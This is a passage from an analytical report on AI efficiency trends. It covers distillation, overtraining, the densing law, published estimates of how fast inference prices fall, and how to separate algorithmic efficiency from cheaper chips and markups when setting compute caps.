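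A teacher can also write text, such as worked solutions to problems, and the student then trains on it with the ordinary loss. Worked solutions can supply the steps behind a result, which raw text often leaves out. This method doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, so a developer can use it on a rival's model through the rival's public service.

A student trained on the teacher's text practises continuing the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own, mistakes included. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch, as *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) explains. The student writes an answer, the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position in that answer, and the developer trains the student to match them. Companies already use the method in products. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) gives the example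 of KAT-Coder-V2, which combines five specialised coding models into one.

Busbridge and colleagues trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and found that improving the teacher past a certain point made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it. They also found that distillation cannot beat ordinary training when both have enough data and computation. Distillation gets a small model to a given quality sooner, as long as the teacher already exists or has other uses and the student's training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size.

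### Training small models for longer

Busbridge and colleagues predict the loss of an ordinarily trained model with

L = E + (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. More parameters and more data both reduce the loss, so a developer can make up for a smaller model with more data. The exchange has a limit. However large D becomes, the term with N remains.

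For a fixed training budget, the best result comes at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers who expect heavy use go far beyond that, a practice known as overtraining. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, up from 1.4 trillion for Llama 1, according to Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. For the version with 8 billion parameters, that is about 1,900 tokens per parameter. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took

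6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the same budget would have trained a model with about 77 billion parameters. That model would probably have been better, but producing each token would have taken almost ten times as much computation.

Overtraining can also reduce total computation if enough people use the model. Suppose an extra 7 × 10²³ FLOP of training lets a model with 8 billion parameters replace one with 16 billion. Each token then takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP, so the savings offset the extra training after about 44 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's service, which processed some 434 billion tokens a day in early 2025, would have reached that total in about 100 days. Under an inference cap, a developer would have reason to overtrain even if the savings never offset the extra training, because inference computation would be scarcer than training computation.

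### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how fast small models improve. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters.

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters that a reference model, trained on a trillion tokens, would need to get the same test scores. To estimate it, the researchers trained a series of small models to work out how loss falls with size, then used larger models to work out how test scores rise as loss falls. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

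They applied the measure to 29 open-weight models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they call the densing law. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched or beat Mistral-7B, from September 2023, with about 35% of the parameters.

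A doubling every 3.3 months is a factor of about 12 a year. For dense models, FLOP per token is proportional to parameter count, so this would put g at about 12 before any gain from attention or caching. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a later estimate of a 3.5-month doubling time, or about 11-fold a year.

Neither figure is safe to extrapolate. Over three years, a doubling time of 3.5 months would shrink a 70-billion-parameter model to 56 million parameters at equal capability. Li illustrates the law with a much smaller reduction, in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on a broad knowledge test. That is a factor of 2.2 a year, although an even smaller model might also have matched it.

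Much of the increase in density also comes from overtraining. Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase largely to more and better training data, and their reference model was trained on only a trillion tokens. The gain still loosens an inference cap, but repeating the tenfold increase in training data from Llama 1 to Llama 3 would take about 150 trillion tokens.

Xiao and colleagues compared several small models with the larger models that developers had distilled or pruned to make them (pruning removes the less useful parts of a model). Only one small model, Gemma-2-9B, had a higher density than its original. The others took less computation to run, but had lost more capability than their reduction in size would justify. The researchers suspect that developers had not trained them for long enough.

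### Costs of recent models

For the leading closed models, the public evidence is about cost. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that OpenAI's o3, which they date to January 2025, could score 75% for about 30 cents a question on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye put the drop at 725-fold, far faster than their average of 13-fold a year across several tests.

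Some of that drop probably reflects a price cut on the same model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about new models, reported that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026, to $1.20 per million output tokens. At the earlier price of $6, $0.0004 would have bought at most 67 output tokens, compared with 333 at the new price, so the estimate seems more likely to be based on the new price. If so, the price cut accounts for a factor of five, although OpenAI said its engineering work had reduced serving costs by only 20%.

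A second comparison covers a wider range of tasks over a much shorter time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its strongest model, in early September 2026. In *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that by the end of that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point lower than Astra on an index that combines many tests, and cost $0.72 per task compared with Astra's $3.26. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

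Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra's, which accounts for most of the difference. The rest must come from using fewer tokens or from Sol's larger discount on cached text. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises fewer output tokens on demanding tasks. But OpenAI sets the prices, and developers of closed models don't disclose parameter counts, so nobody outside the company can tell from these figures how much less computation Sol needs, or whether distillation is the reason.

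### How close the match is

A small model can match a larger one on a test and still store far fewer facts. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. A model cannot work out the answers by reasoning. Across 100 open-weight models, the densing law predicted that accuracy at a given size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month, but the measured rise was 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li concludes that better training fits reasoning skills into fewer parameters, but that each obscure fact still uses storage capacity. Li cites earlier research that puts this capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

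This limits how small a knowledgeable model can be, but it may not limit how little computation the model needs. Li found that total parameters predicted factual knowledge in mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters did. A developer can therefore store facts in experts that are inactive for most tokens, though this takes more memory.

Overall scores can also hide a loss in one area. GPT-6.2 Sol improved on the general index, but Artificial Analysis found that it scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on coding. The main cause was a 14-point drop on a test of software questions, where the newer model more often left out key facts.

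Average scores are a poor measure of reliability. Two models can both average 75% on a test when one answers the same 75% of questions correctly every time and the other has a 75% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. If each has to answer a question correctly three times in a row, the first succeeds on 75% of questions and the second on 42%. This difference matters to users who can't check the answers.

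Training on material that resembles the test can inflate a score too, and distillation makes such material easy to produce, because a teacher model can write as many practice questions as the developer wants. Xiao and colleagues left out models with additional training on instructions for this reason, but they note that many developers already mix similar data into the main training run. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that removing benchmarks that showed signs of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged but shifted the estimated yearly change in quality-adjusted prices by a factor of about 1.6. A regulator who estimated g from the same kind of benchmark could make an error of similar size, even if the tests ranked the models correctly.

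### What a training cap would change

A distilled model can exist only if someone has trained its teacher, so Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* adds the teacher's training to the distilled model's training total. If a teacher took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and its student another 2 × 10²⁶, the student counts as 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP and exceeds the limit of 10²⁷, although each training run on its own is within it.

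Near the limit, then, distillation would lose much of its appeal. Busbridge and colleagues found that when a developer has to train a teacher for only one student, training the small model in the ordinary way is a better use of the computation. Developers could still overtrain small models, because a model with 8 billion parameters would reach 10²⁷ FLOP only after about 21,000 trillion tokens, some 1,400 times what Meta used for Llama 3. They would run short of useful text long before that.

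The limit also leaves room for very large teachers, since 10²⁷ FLOP is enough to train a dense model with about 2.9 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Students could keep improving until they had learned what they could from the best teacher the law allowed, so the cap would slow these gains only gradually. MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would slow them much sooner. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took 72% of that amount.

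Enforcing the rule would require knowing which models' outputs were used to train each model. Under Aguirre's definition, if a model trained on unedited AI text from the web, the computation used to train whatever model wrote that text would count toward the new model's total, so a developer who trained on ordinary web pages could exceed the limit without intending to distil anything. Tests for deliberate distillation are at an early stage. Li cites a method that detects it with more than 94% accuracy from how a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens. Li also proposes comparing two models' false answers about obscure facts, since related models tend to make the same mistakes.

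A training cap would do little to limit the use of small models that already exist. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can keep running it, and a service that gets more output under an inference cap by switching to one could keep that gain.

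## How fast the cost of a fixed level of performance is falling

To estimate how fast the cost is falling, researchers fix a level of performance and track the lowest price at which anyone could buy it. Comparing only two models, such as o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, gives a rate that depends heavily on which two are chosen. Published estimates of the yearly fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold, mostly because researchers price different things, cover different months or include different models.

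The estimates below all measure prices rather than numbers of operations. Cheaper chips and stronger competition also lower prices but don't loosen a cap stated in FLOP/s, so none of these rates can be used as g.

### Following one score over time

The usual method is to choose a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and find the cheapest model on the market at each date that scores at least that high. Researchers then fit an exponential curve to those prices by drawing a straight line through their logarithms, and calculate the yearly fall from the line's slope.

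Adamczewski (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, did this for the research institute Epoch AI, using six benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and chat. One series follows the 33% that GPT-4 scored on GPQA Diamond, the science exam on which o3 and Luna scored 75%. Epoch AI's data give the cheapest model at each step:

| Release | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
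|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Over these 21 months the fitted curve falls from $53 to $0.08, or about 40-fold a year. The first and last prices in the table give a fall of only 27-fold a year. The same calculation in May 2024 would have given about 130-fold, because almost all of the fall came in the first 14 months. The performance level is also low. The exam offers four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, and a small model needs little scientific knowledge to match GPT-4 on it.

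Across the six benchmarks, the price of a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year. In Epoch AI's fitted prices, the rates near 9-fold are for levels that GPT-3.5 Turbo reached in 2023. The rate near 900-fold is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond and is based on four models released within seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the yearly figure assumes the same pace for another five months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist, and *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025), a talk by one of the study's researchers, repeated the warning.

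The series also overlap. Phi 4 is the last model in three of the four series on GPQA Diamond, so its unusually low price raises three estimates.

### Price per token and price per test

Prices per token are a fair comparison only if models use similar numbers of tokens, and reasoning models use many more. Suppose an older model charges $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 500 tokens, while a newer one charges $2 per million but uses 10,000 tokens. The price per token has fallen fivefold, but the price per answer has risen fourfold, from half a cent to 2 cents. The price of completing a test is therefore a closer measure of the computation that a cap limits.

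Gundlach and colleagues therefore priced whole tests. They took the lowest input and output prices for each model from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens the model had used on each benchmark, which Epoch AI had recorded. If a model's price changed, they counted each price as a separate data point, which gave them 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond. They then fitted one equation to all the scores on a benchmark at once:

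log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error

Here price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain, so going from 50% to 75% counts as much as going from 75% to 90%. β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs at a given time, and β₂ measures how fast the price of a given score changes. The price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year, so a β₂ of −1.67 means a 5.3-fold fall per year.

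For their main estimates, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that was both weaker and more expensive than an earlier one. Among the remaining models, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, it fell 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it used only 13 data points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may have risen.

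The estimates depend considerably on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues put back the weak and expensive models they had dropped, the yearly falls in cost shrank to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and 7.0-fold on AIME. They suspect that many of those models were built for other goals, such as speed. When they used only open-weight models and again left out the weak and expensive ones, the falls were 4.6-fold on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME.

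A single β₂ also implies that the price of reaching every score falls at the same rate, which isn't true of these data. When Gundlach and colleagues divided GPQA Diamond into ranges of scores, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest range and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The 5.3-fold figure averages over these differences, so it could badly mislead a regulator interested in one level of performance.

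Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's. They counted the extra tokens that newer models use. They left out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast because the technology was new. They also had nearly ten times as many models for each benchmark, so a few cheap releases had less effect on their estimates.

Even with the same prices, the choice of curve-fitting method can change the estimated yearly fall in cost by a factor of four. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it over five rounds. GPT-4's score cost about $0.60 per task in June 2023, and Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, matched it for $0.0014. Across all score levels, a line that minimises errors in the logarithm of cost gives a halving time of 2.37 months, or a 33-fold fall per year. Minimising errors in the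 dates instead gives 1.67 months, or 146-fold, and a compromise between the two gives about two months, or 64-fold. These fits apply mid-2025 prices to each model's release date, which could make open-weight models look cheaper at release than they were if the companies that host them have since cut prices.

### Price per correct answer

A cheap model is no bargain if it usually fails. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, account for this by dividing the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds:

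cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

The cost per correct answer is the price per attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds a fifth of the time costs 5 cents per correct answer, while one that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 4 cents. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and leaves out the cost of checking which attempt was right.

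Erol and colleagues also priced a human expert for each kind of problem, from typical pay and the time needed. For every problem they took the cheapest option, whether model or expert, and averaged over the benchmark. They repeated this as ten models came out between May 2024 and February 2025, and fitted the curve

V(t) = a × e^(−bt) + c,

where V is the average cost, t is the time in months and c is a floor. The part above the floor halved every ln 2 ÷ b months. That was 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 7.1 months on the 2024 AIME. Over a full year, the first rate gives a 24.5-fold fall (2^(12/2.6)) and the second a 3.2-fold fall. If the floor is above zero, the total cost falls more slowly than these figures suggest.

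The result is hard to apply to a cap because it includes the cost of a human expert. An AIME problem cost $14.67 on average with only the expert and GPT-4o mini available, and $2.03 with the expert and o3-mini. GPT-4o mini costs less than $1 per million tokens, so nearly all of the $14.67 must be the expert's pay. Most of the difference therefore comes from o3-mini solving problems that GPT-4o mini could not. This gain in capability is little evidence of how fast the cost of an existing capability falls.

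Erol and colleagues found that prices for easier arithmetic and tests of knowledge fell sharply with the first few model releases and then leveled off. An exponential curve would fit those prices poorly, and a yearly rate of decline estimated from the first months would have been far too high for the later ones.

### Slower falls as a level ages

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the most recent of the large estimates. It tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023, that price has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter.

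If a price falls by a fraction q each quarter, 1 − q of it is left after one quarter and (1 − q)⁴ after a year. The yearly factor is therefore

1 ÷ (1 − q)⁴.

For q = 0.47 this is 1 ÷ 0.53⁴, or about 13. Roodman and Bye, who summarised the report, add that coarser evidence suggests a similar pace since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. The 2025 study's data fit that fairly well. The price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, or roughly tenfold a year.

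The average combines a fast early decline with a much slower later one. Just after a model first reaches a score, the price of that score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year (1 ÷ 0.34⁴). Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year (1 ÷ 0.68⁴). If the rate slows steadily between those points, the price falls about 350-fold over the two years, compared with about 5,600-fold at the initial pace.

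The other studies show signs of the same slowdown. The price of GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond fell from $37.50 to $0.13 in 14 months, then by only one cent in the next seven. Gundlach and colleagues' 31-fold rate is for the highest scores on the same exam, most of which models had reached only recently, while even early models could reach the lowest scores. How recently a level was first reached probably also explains part of the huge range in Epoch AI's 2025 study, since its 900-fold figure is for a level first reached only seven months before the series ended.

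The cause of the slowdown isn't clear. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium when it alone offers a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. A shrinking premium wouldn't loosen a cap. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers may make more use of distillation and mixture-of-experts designs in their stronger models, which would loosen a cap.

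The order of releases can also exaggerate the early fall in price. Suppose a company releases a large model that sets a record, and a day later releases a small one that reaches the same score for a tenth of the price. The series then begins with a tenfold drop in one day, although the company had already developed both models when it released the first. If it had released them together, the series would not show this drop.

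Whatever the cause, the 13-fold average understates the rate of decline for performance levels that models have just reached and overstates it for levels they reached years ago. Before using any of these rates, a regulator would need to know how long ago models first reached the capabilities the cap is meant to restrain.

### Prices across the whole market

Studies that look for the cheapest model leave out most of what companies sell. Zhu looked at the whole market for text and code models instead. He estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, and then fitted

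log(price per token) = α + β × capability + an effect for each month.

The monthly effects show that the price of a given capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 1.1-fold to 2.4-fold. Prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that were more capable than older ones but cost about as much.

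The fall was also uneven. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, because several cheap and capable models entered the data in those months. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. The rate estimated by fitting an exponential curve therefore depends heavily on whether the period includes one of these sharp drops.

Zhu's rate is so low only partly because he averaged over the market. He also tracked the lowest price per token among models above the median capability of January 2025, much as Epoch AI did in its first study, and that price fell only 1.6-fold a year. Above the 75th percentile, it fell 2.3-fold. But among 56 models with usage data from one marketplace in 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year, or about 22-fold when he gave more weight to the most used models. Those two figures are very uncertain, but they show that the choice of models can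 matter more than the formula.

Zhu's results need not contradict Roodman's 13-fold figure, because a newer model can cost the same per token and still make a test cheaper by using fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish that it had fallen. His data were weak for this purpose, since they rest on one round of token counts from the summer of 2026 and include only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data. He says he cannot use them to test Epoch AI's result. The data also use list prices, which exclude the discounts many customers get for cached text and bulk orders.

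### The estimates side by side

| Study | Period | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | November 2021 to February 2025 | A token from the cheapest model at each level | 9- to 900-fold; 40-fold for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond |
| WeirdML results | 2023 to 2025 | A coding task | About 64-fold; 33 to 146 depending on the fit |
| Erol and colleagues | May 2024 to February 2025 | A correct answer, from a model or an expert | 24.5-fold on MATH-500; 3.2-fold on AIME 2024 |
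| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A whole test | 5.3-fold on GPQA Diamond (2.4 to 11.5); 11.7-fold on mock AIME (5.3 to 25.9); 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified (0.7 to 32) |
| Roodman | Since 2023 | The cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold on average; 75-fold at first, 4.7-fold after two years |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | A token, across the whole market | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) |

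Gundlach and colleagues and Roodman come closest to measuring what a cap restrains, because both price complete tests and neither includes human labour. Their findings agree more closely than their headline figures do. On mathematics, Roodman and Bye report that prices fall 16- to 19-fold a year, which is within Gundlach and colleagues' interval for AIME. Some of the remaining gap may come from the periods studied, since Roodman's data begin in 2023 and run well into 2026. Gundlach and colleagues also fit one rate to models of all ages, while Roodman follows each score from when a model first reached it and so includes the early months, when prices fall steeply.

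The shortest series give the least reliable estimates of a yearly rate. Erol and colleagues had nine months of releases, and some of Epoch AI's steepest trends cover even less time. At the other extreme, Zhu's figure covers a year and a half in which token prices barely changed, while reasoning models made the number of tokens per answer more important. The best-supported estimate is that the price of a fixed level of performance on a test falls roughly 5- to 13-fold a year, and faster soon after a model first reaches that level.

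### The rising cost of the best performance

While each existing level of performance gets cheaper, the best available has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They explain that if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the record costs ten times as much as before. They cite OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle in its most intensive setting.

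Cottier argues that reasoning models do better the more computation they use, so a new capability often appears first at great expense, and within a year or two many people can afford it. He was concerned that evaluators might have to spend millions of dollars a year to test what AI can do before its abilities become cheap.

An inference cap would similarly allow only a few copies of a new capability to run at once if each copy took an enormous amount of computation. If the capability's cost then fell 75-fold in the first year, and only a third of that fall on a logarithmic scale came from fewer operations, the same cap would still allow about four times as many copies a year later.

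## Separating efficiency from cheaper chips and lower prices

The price of an AI task can fall because the model performs fewer operations, because each operation costs less, or because the seller takes a smaller profit:

price per task = FLOP per task × cost per FLOP × markup

The markup is the price divided by the seller's cost. If in one year the number of operations falls 2-fold, the cost per operation falls 1.5-fold and the markup falls 1.2-fold, then the price falls 3.6-fold.

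A fixed cap on computation rate loosens only when the same work takes fewer operations. Cheaper chips let more companies afford a system that runs at the cap, and thinner margins lower customers' bills, but neither increases how much work a single system can do under the cap.

The most direct estimate of the efficiency gain is about threefold a year, well below the 5- to 13-fold yearly fall in prices. But that estimate is itself inferred from prices and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

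### How Gundlach and colleagues split the price

The threefold estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who started from their prices for running whole tests. To remove the effect of markups, they looked only at open-weight models. A company with a closed model is often its only seller and can charge well above cost. Anyone may host an open-weight model, so a host with a high markup should lose customers to a cheaper one, and the lowest price should be close to the cost of running the model.

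On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 4.60 a year among open-weight models and 5.32 among all models. The ratio of these factors, 1.15, roughly measures how much shrinking markups on closed models added to the fall.

The next step removes the effect of cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a fixed amount of computing drops by 30% a year. After one year 70% of the cost is left, which is a 1.43-fold fall (1 ÷ 0.7). The efficiency gain is therefore

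4.60 ÷ 1.43 = 3.22,

with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The same steps give 3.28 for the mock AIME. Gundlach and colleagues could not do this for SWE-bench Verified, because almost all the models with scores on it were closed.

| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in price, all models | 5.32 | 11.66 |
| Part due to competition | 1.15 | 2.49 |
| Yearly fall in price, open-weight models | 4.60 | 4.68 |
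| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Part due to efficiency | 3.22 (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.28 (1.4 to 7.9) |

On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for 70% of the fall in price on GPQA Diamond and 48% on the mock AIME.

The competition factor is hard to believe. The two tests cover much the same companies and months, so shrinking markups should have lowered prices on both by similar amounts, yet the factor is 2.49 on the mock AIME and 1.15 on the other test. Chance could explain the difference, since the samples are small and the intervals for open-weight models and all models overlap on both tests. Developers of closed models may instead have improved faster than developers of open ones at solving mathematics problems with fewer operations, in which case the split would count some of their efficiency gain as competition. If all of the 2.49 were efficiency, the yearly efficiency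 gain on the mock AIME would be 8.2-fold instead of 3.3-fold.

### The choice of models and hardware prices

The threefold figure depends heavily on leaving out models that were both weaker and more expensive than an earlier one. With every open-weight model included, the estimate for GPQA Diamond drops to 0.85, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.7. A value below 1 means models became less efficient. The estimate for the mock AIME drops to 1.9, with an interval from 0.96 to 3.6. Both intervals include 1, so neither result rules out zero progress.

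The restricted sample is more relevant to a cap, because a company at its limit would choose the most efficient model it could get. But the restriction also makes the sample more likely to show progress. An expensive early model stays in because no earlier model beats it, while an equally expensive later one drops out. This steepens the fitted line even if the typical new model is no more efficient than the typical old one.

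The hardware correction has a smaller problem. Gundlach and colleagues took their figure from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. The 30% is the yearly rise in performance per dollar, which corresponds to a 23% fall in cost. The right divisor would therefore be 1.30, giving an efficiency gain of 3.5-fold on GPQA Diamond and 3.6-fold on the mock AIME.

More recent data point the other way. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold each quarter rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%), which would make the efficiency gain about 3.1-fold on both tests. But chips sold in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those sold in 2024, as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Using that figure instead would reduce the efficiency gain to 2.4-fold, but would probably overcorrect for cheaper chips, since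 hosts also run chips they bought earlier.

Both hardware series only approximate what a host pays. Rahman's estimate uses release prices that include a share of the cost of the server around each chip, as Epoch AI explains, while the newer one uses purchase prices for the chips alone. A host that rents its chips pays a rate that also depends on the owner's profit. Still, the estimate stays between about 2.4 and 3.6 whichever series is used, a much narrower range than its statistical interval.

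### Prices from a single day

In an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, the same team tried a method that needs no estimate of chip prices. They compared what hosts charged in mid-2025 for old and new models. On any given day, hosts run all their models on current hardware, so cheaper chips can't explain why a newer model costs less than an older one of equal quality.

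A regression on models that scored between 40% and 70% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, gave a yearly price fall of three- to fourfold for open-weight models. Tracking the record-low price within each of three score ranges instead gave falls of 7- to 28-fold, with a geometric mean of 11.8.

The regression result is close to 3.2, but this is weak confirmation because both studies used prices from Artificial Analysis. The earlier analysis also measured price per token, so it didn't account for the extra tokens that newer models use. And it may have overstated the cost of old models. In their later data, Gundlach and colleagues noticed that a model's lowest price sometimes rises because cheap hosts stop offering it. A 2025 price for a 2023 model could therefore be higher than the cost of running it efficiently, which would exaggerate later progress.

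Parameter counts avoid the problem of prices. Xiao and colleagues estimated that the number of parameters needed for a given performance halves about every 3.3 months, and that the price of that performance halves every 2.6 months. Over a year, the parameter count falls 12-fold and the price 24-fold, so smaller models would explain most of the fall in price and everything else only a factor of two. That would put the efficiency gain far above threefold. But the estimate covers 2023 and 2024, when developers were rapidly increasing the training data for small models, and it ignores how many tokens a model needs for each answer.

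### Energy measurements

Energy use provides a check that doesn't depend on profit margins. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave about a million chat and reasoning questions to models small enough to run outside a data centre. They divided the share of questions a model answered successfully by the average power its chip drew. From 2023 to 2025, the best combination of model and chip improved 5.3-fold on this measure. They attribute a factor of 3.1 of this gain to better models and 1.7 to better hardware.

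Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1 figure as similar to their own estimate of threefold a year. But 3.1 is the total over two years, or about 1.8-fold a year (√3.1).

Even 1.8 doesn't measure g, because the quality of the answers changed. The best model of 2023 successfully answered 23.2% of the questions and the best model of 2025 answered 71.3%, or 3.1 times as many. This rise in accuracy is the factor for better models. A regulator would need to know how much less computation a 2025 model takes to match the 23.2%. That saving could be much larger, because a far smaller model might be enough.

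The study's other results allow a rough comparison at equal quality. Llama-3.1-8B, the best small model of 2024 in the study, answered 48.7% of the questions. In 2025, Qwen3-4B, which has half as many parameters, averaged 49.6% across the four sets of questions. That suggests the computation needed per token at this quality halved in about a year. But the two averages may weight the questions differently, and the newer model may write longer answers.

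Energy use is also a poor measure of how many operations a model performs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-centre chip delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule when it processed 64 questions together instead of one at a time. Moving to 4-bit numbers also cut energy use severalfold. Neither change reduces the number of operations the model needs for an answer.

Google has published a much larger figure from a live service. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the energy for a median text prompt to the Gemini assistant fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. It attributes a factor of 23 to model improvements and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The techniques it credits include mixture-of-experts, distillation and quantization.

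That 23-fold gain is not an estimate of g either. Google didn't hold the quality of the answers or the mix of prompts fixed, and its method of finding the median can make the reported energy drop suddenly. Elsworth and colleagues calculate each model's average energy per prompt, rank the models by that average, and report the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Suppose a small model uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and a large one uses 4. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 49% to 51%, the reported median falls 20-fold, although neither model has become more efficient.

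### Where prices and operations diverge

Even among open-weight models, prices can fall for reasons other than efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues removed models with a price of zero, which they took to be promotions, but a host can also charge something and still sell below cost, using investors' money to cover the loss. Such a subsidy changes the estimated yearly rate only if it grows or shrinks. Suppose hosts charged 20% above cost in April 2024 and 20% below it in November 2025. Prices would have fallen by an extra factor of 1.5 over those 19 months, or about 1.3 a year, and the true efficiency gain would be 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold. If hosts were instead moving from losses to profits, the estimate would be too low.

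Open-weight models also trail the best closed models by a few months, according to Gundlach and colleagues. If that lag stays constant, both groups improve at the same rate, and the rate measured on open models also applies to the frontier. The open-model rate overstates frontier progress if open models are catching up and understates it if they are falling further behind.

Some savings don reduce cost without reducing the number of operations, which is a more serious problem for a cap on operations performed. The LessWrong post acknowledges that its measure of progress includes quantization and better scheduling. The later study has the same weakness, because its trend includes price cuts on unchanged models. The threefold figure is therefore probably too high for a cap on operations performed, though it fits a cap on rated capacity better.

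The choice of hardware series affects how much of the saving from quantization is included in the efficiency estimate. A series that rates each chip in its fastest format would count the B200's fourfold speed-up from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers as cheaper hardware, and the division would remove it from the efficiency gain. Epoch AI's newer series multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, so the B200 has the same rating in both formats. Any saving from shorter numbers therefore stays in the efficiency gain. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses 32-bit speed, although AI developers usually work with shorter and faster formats.

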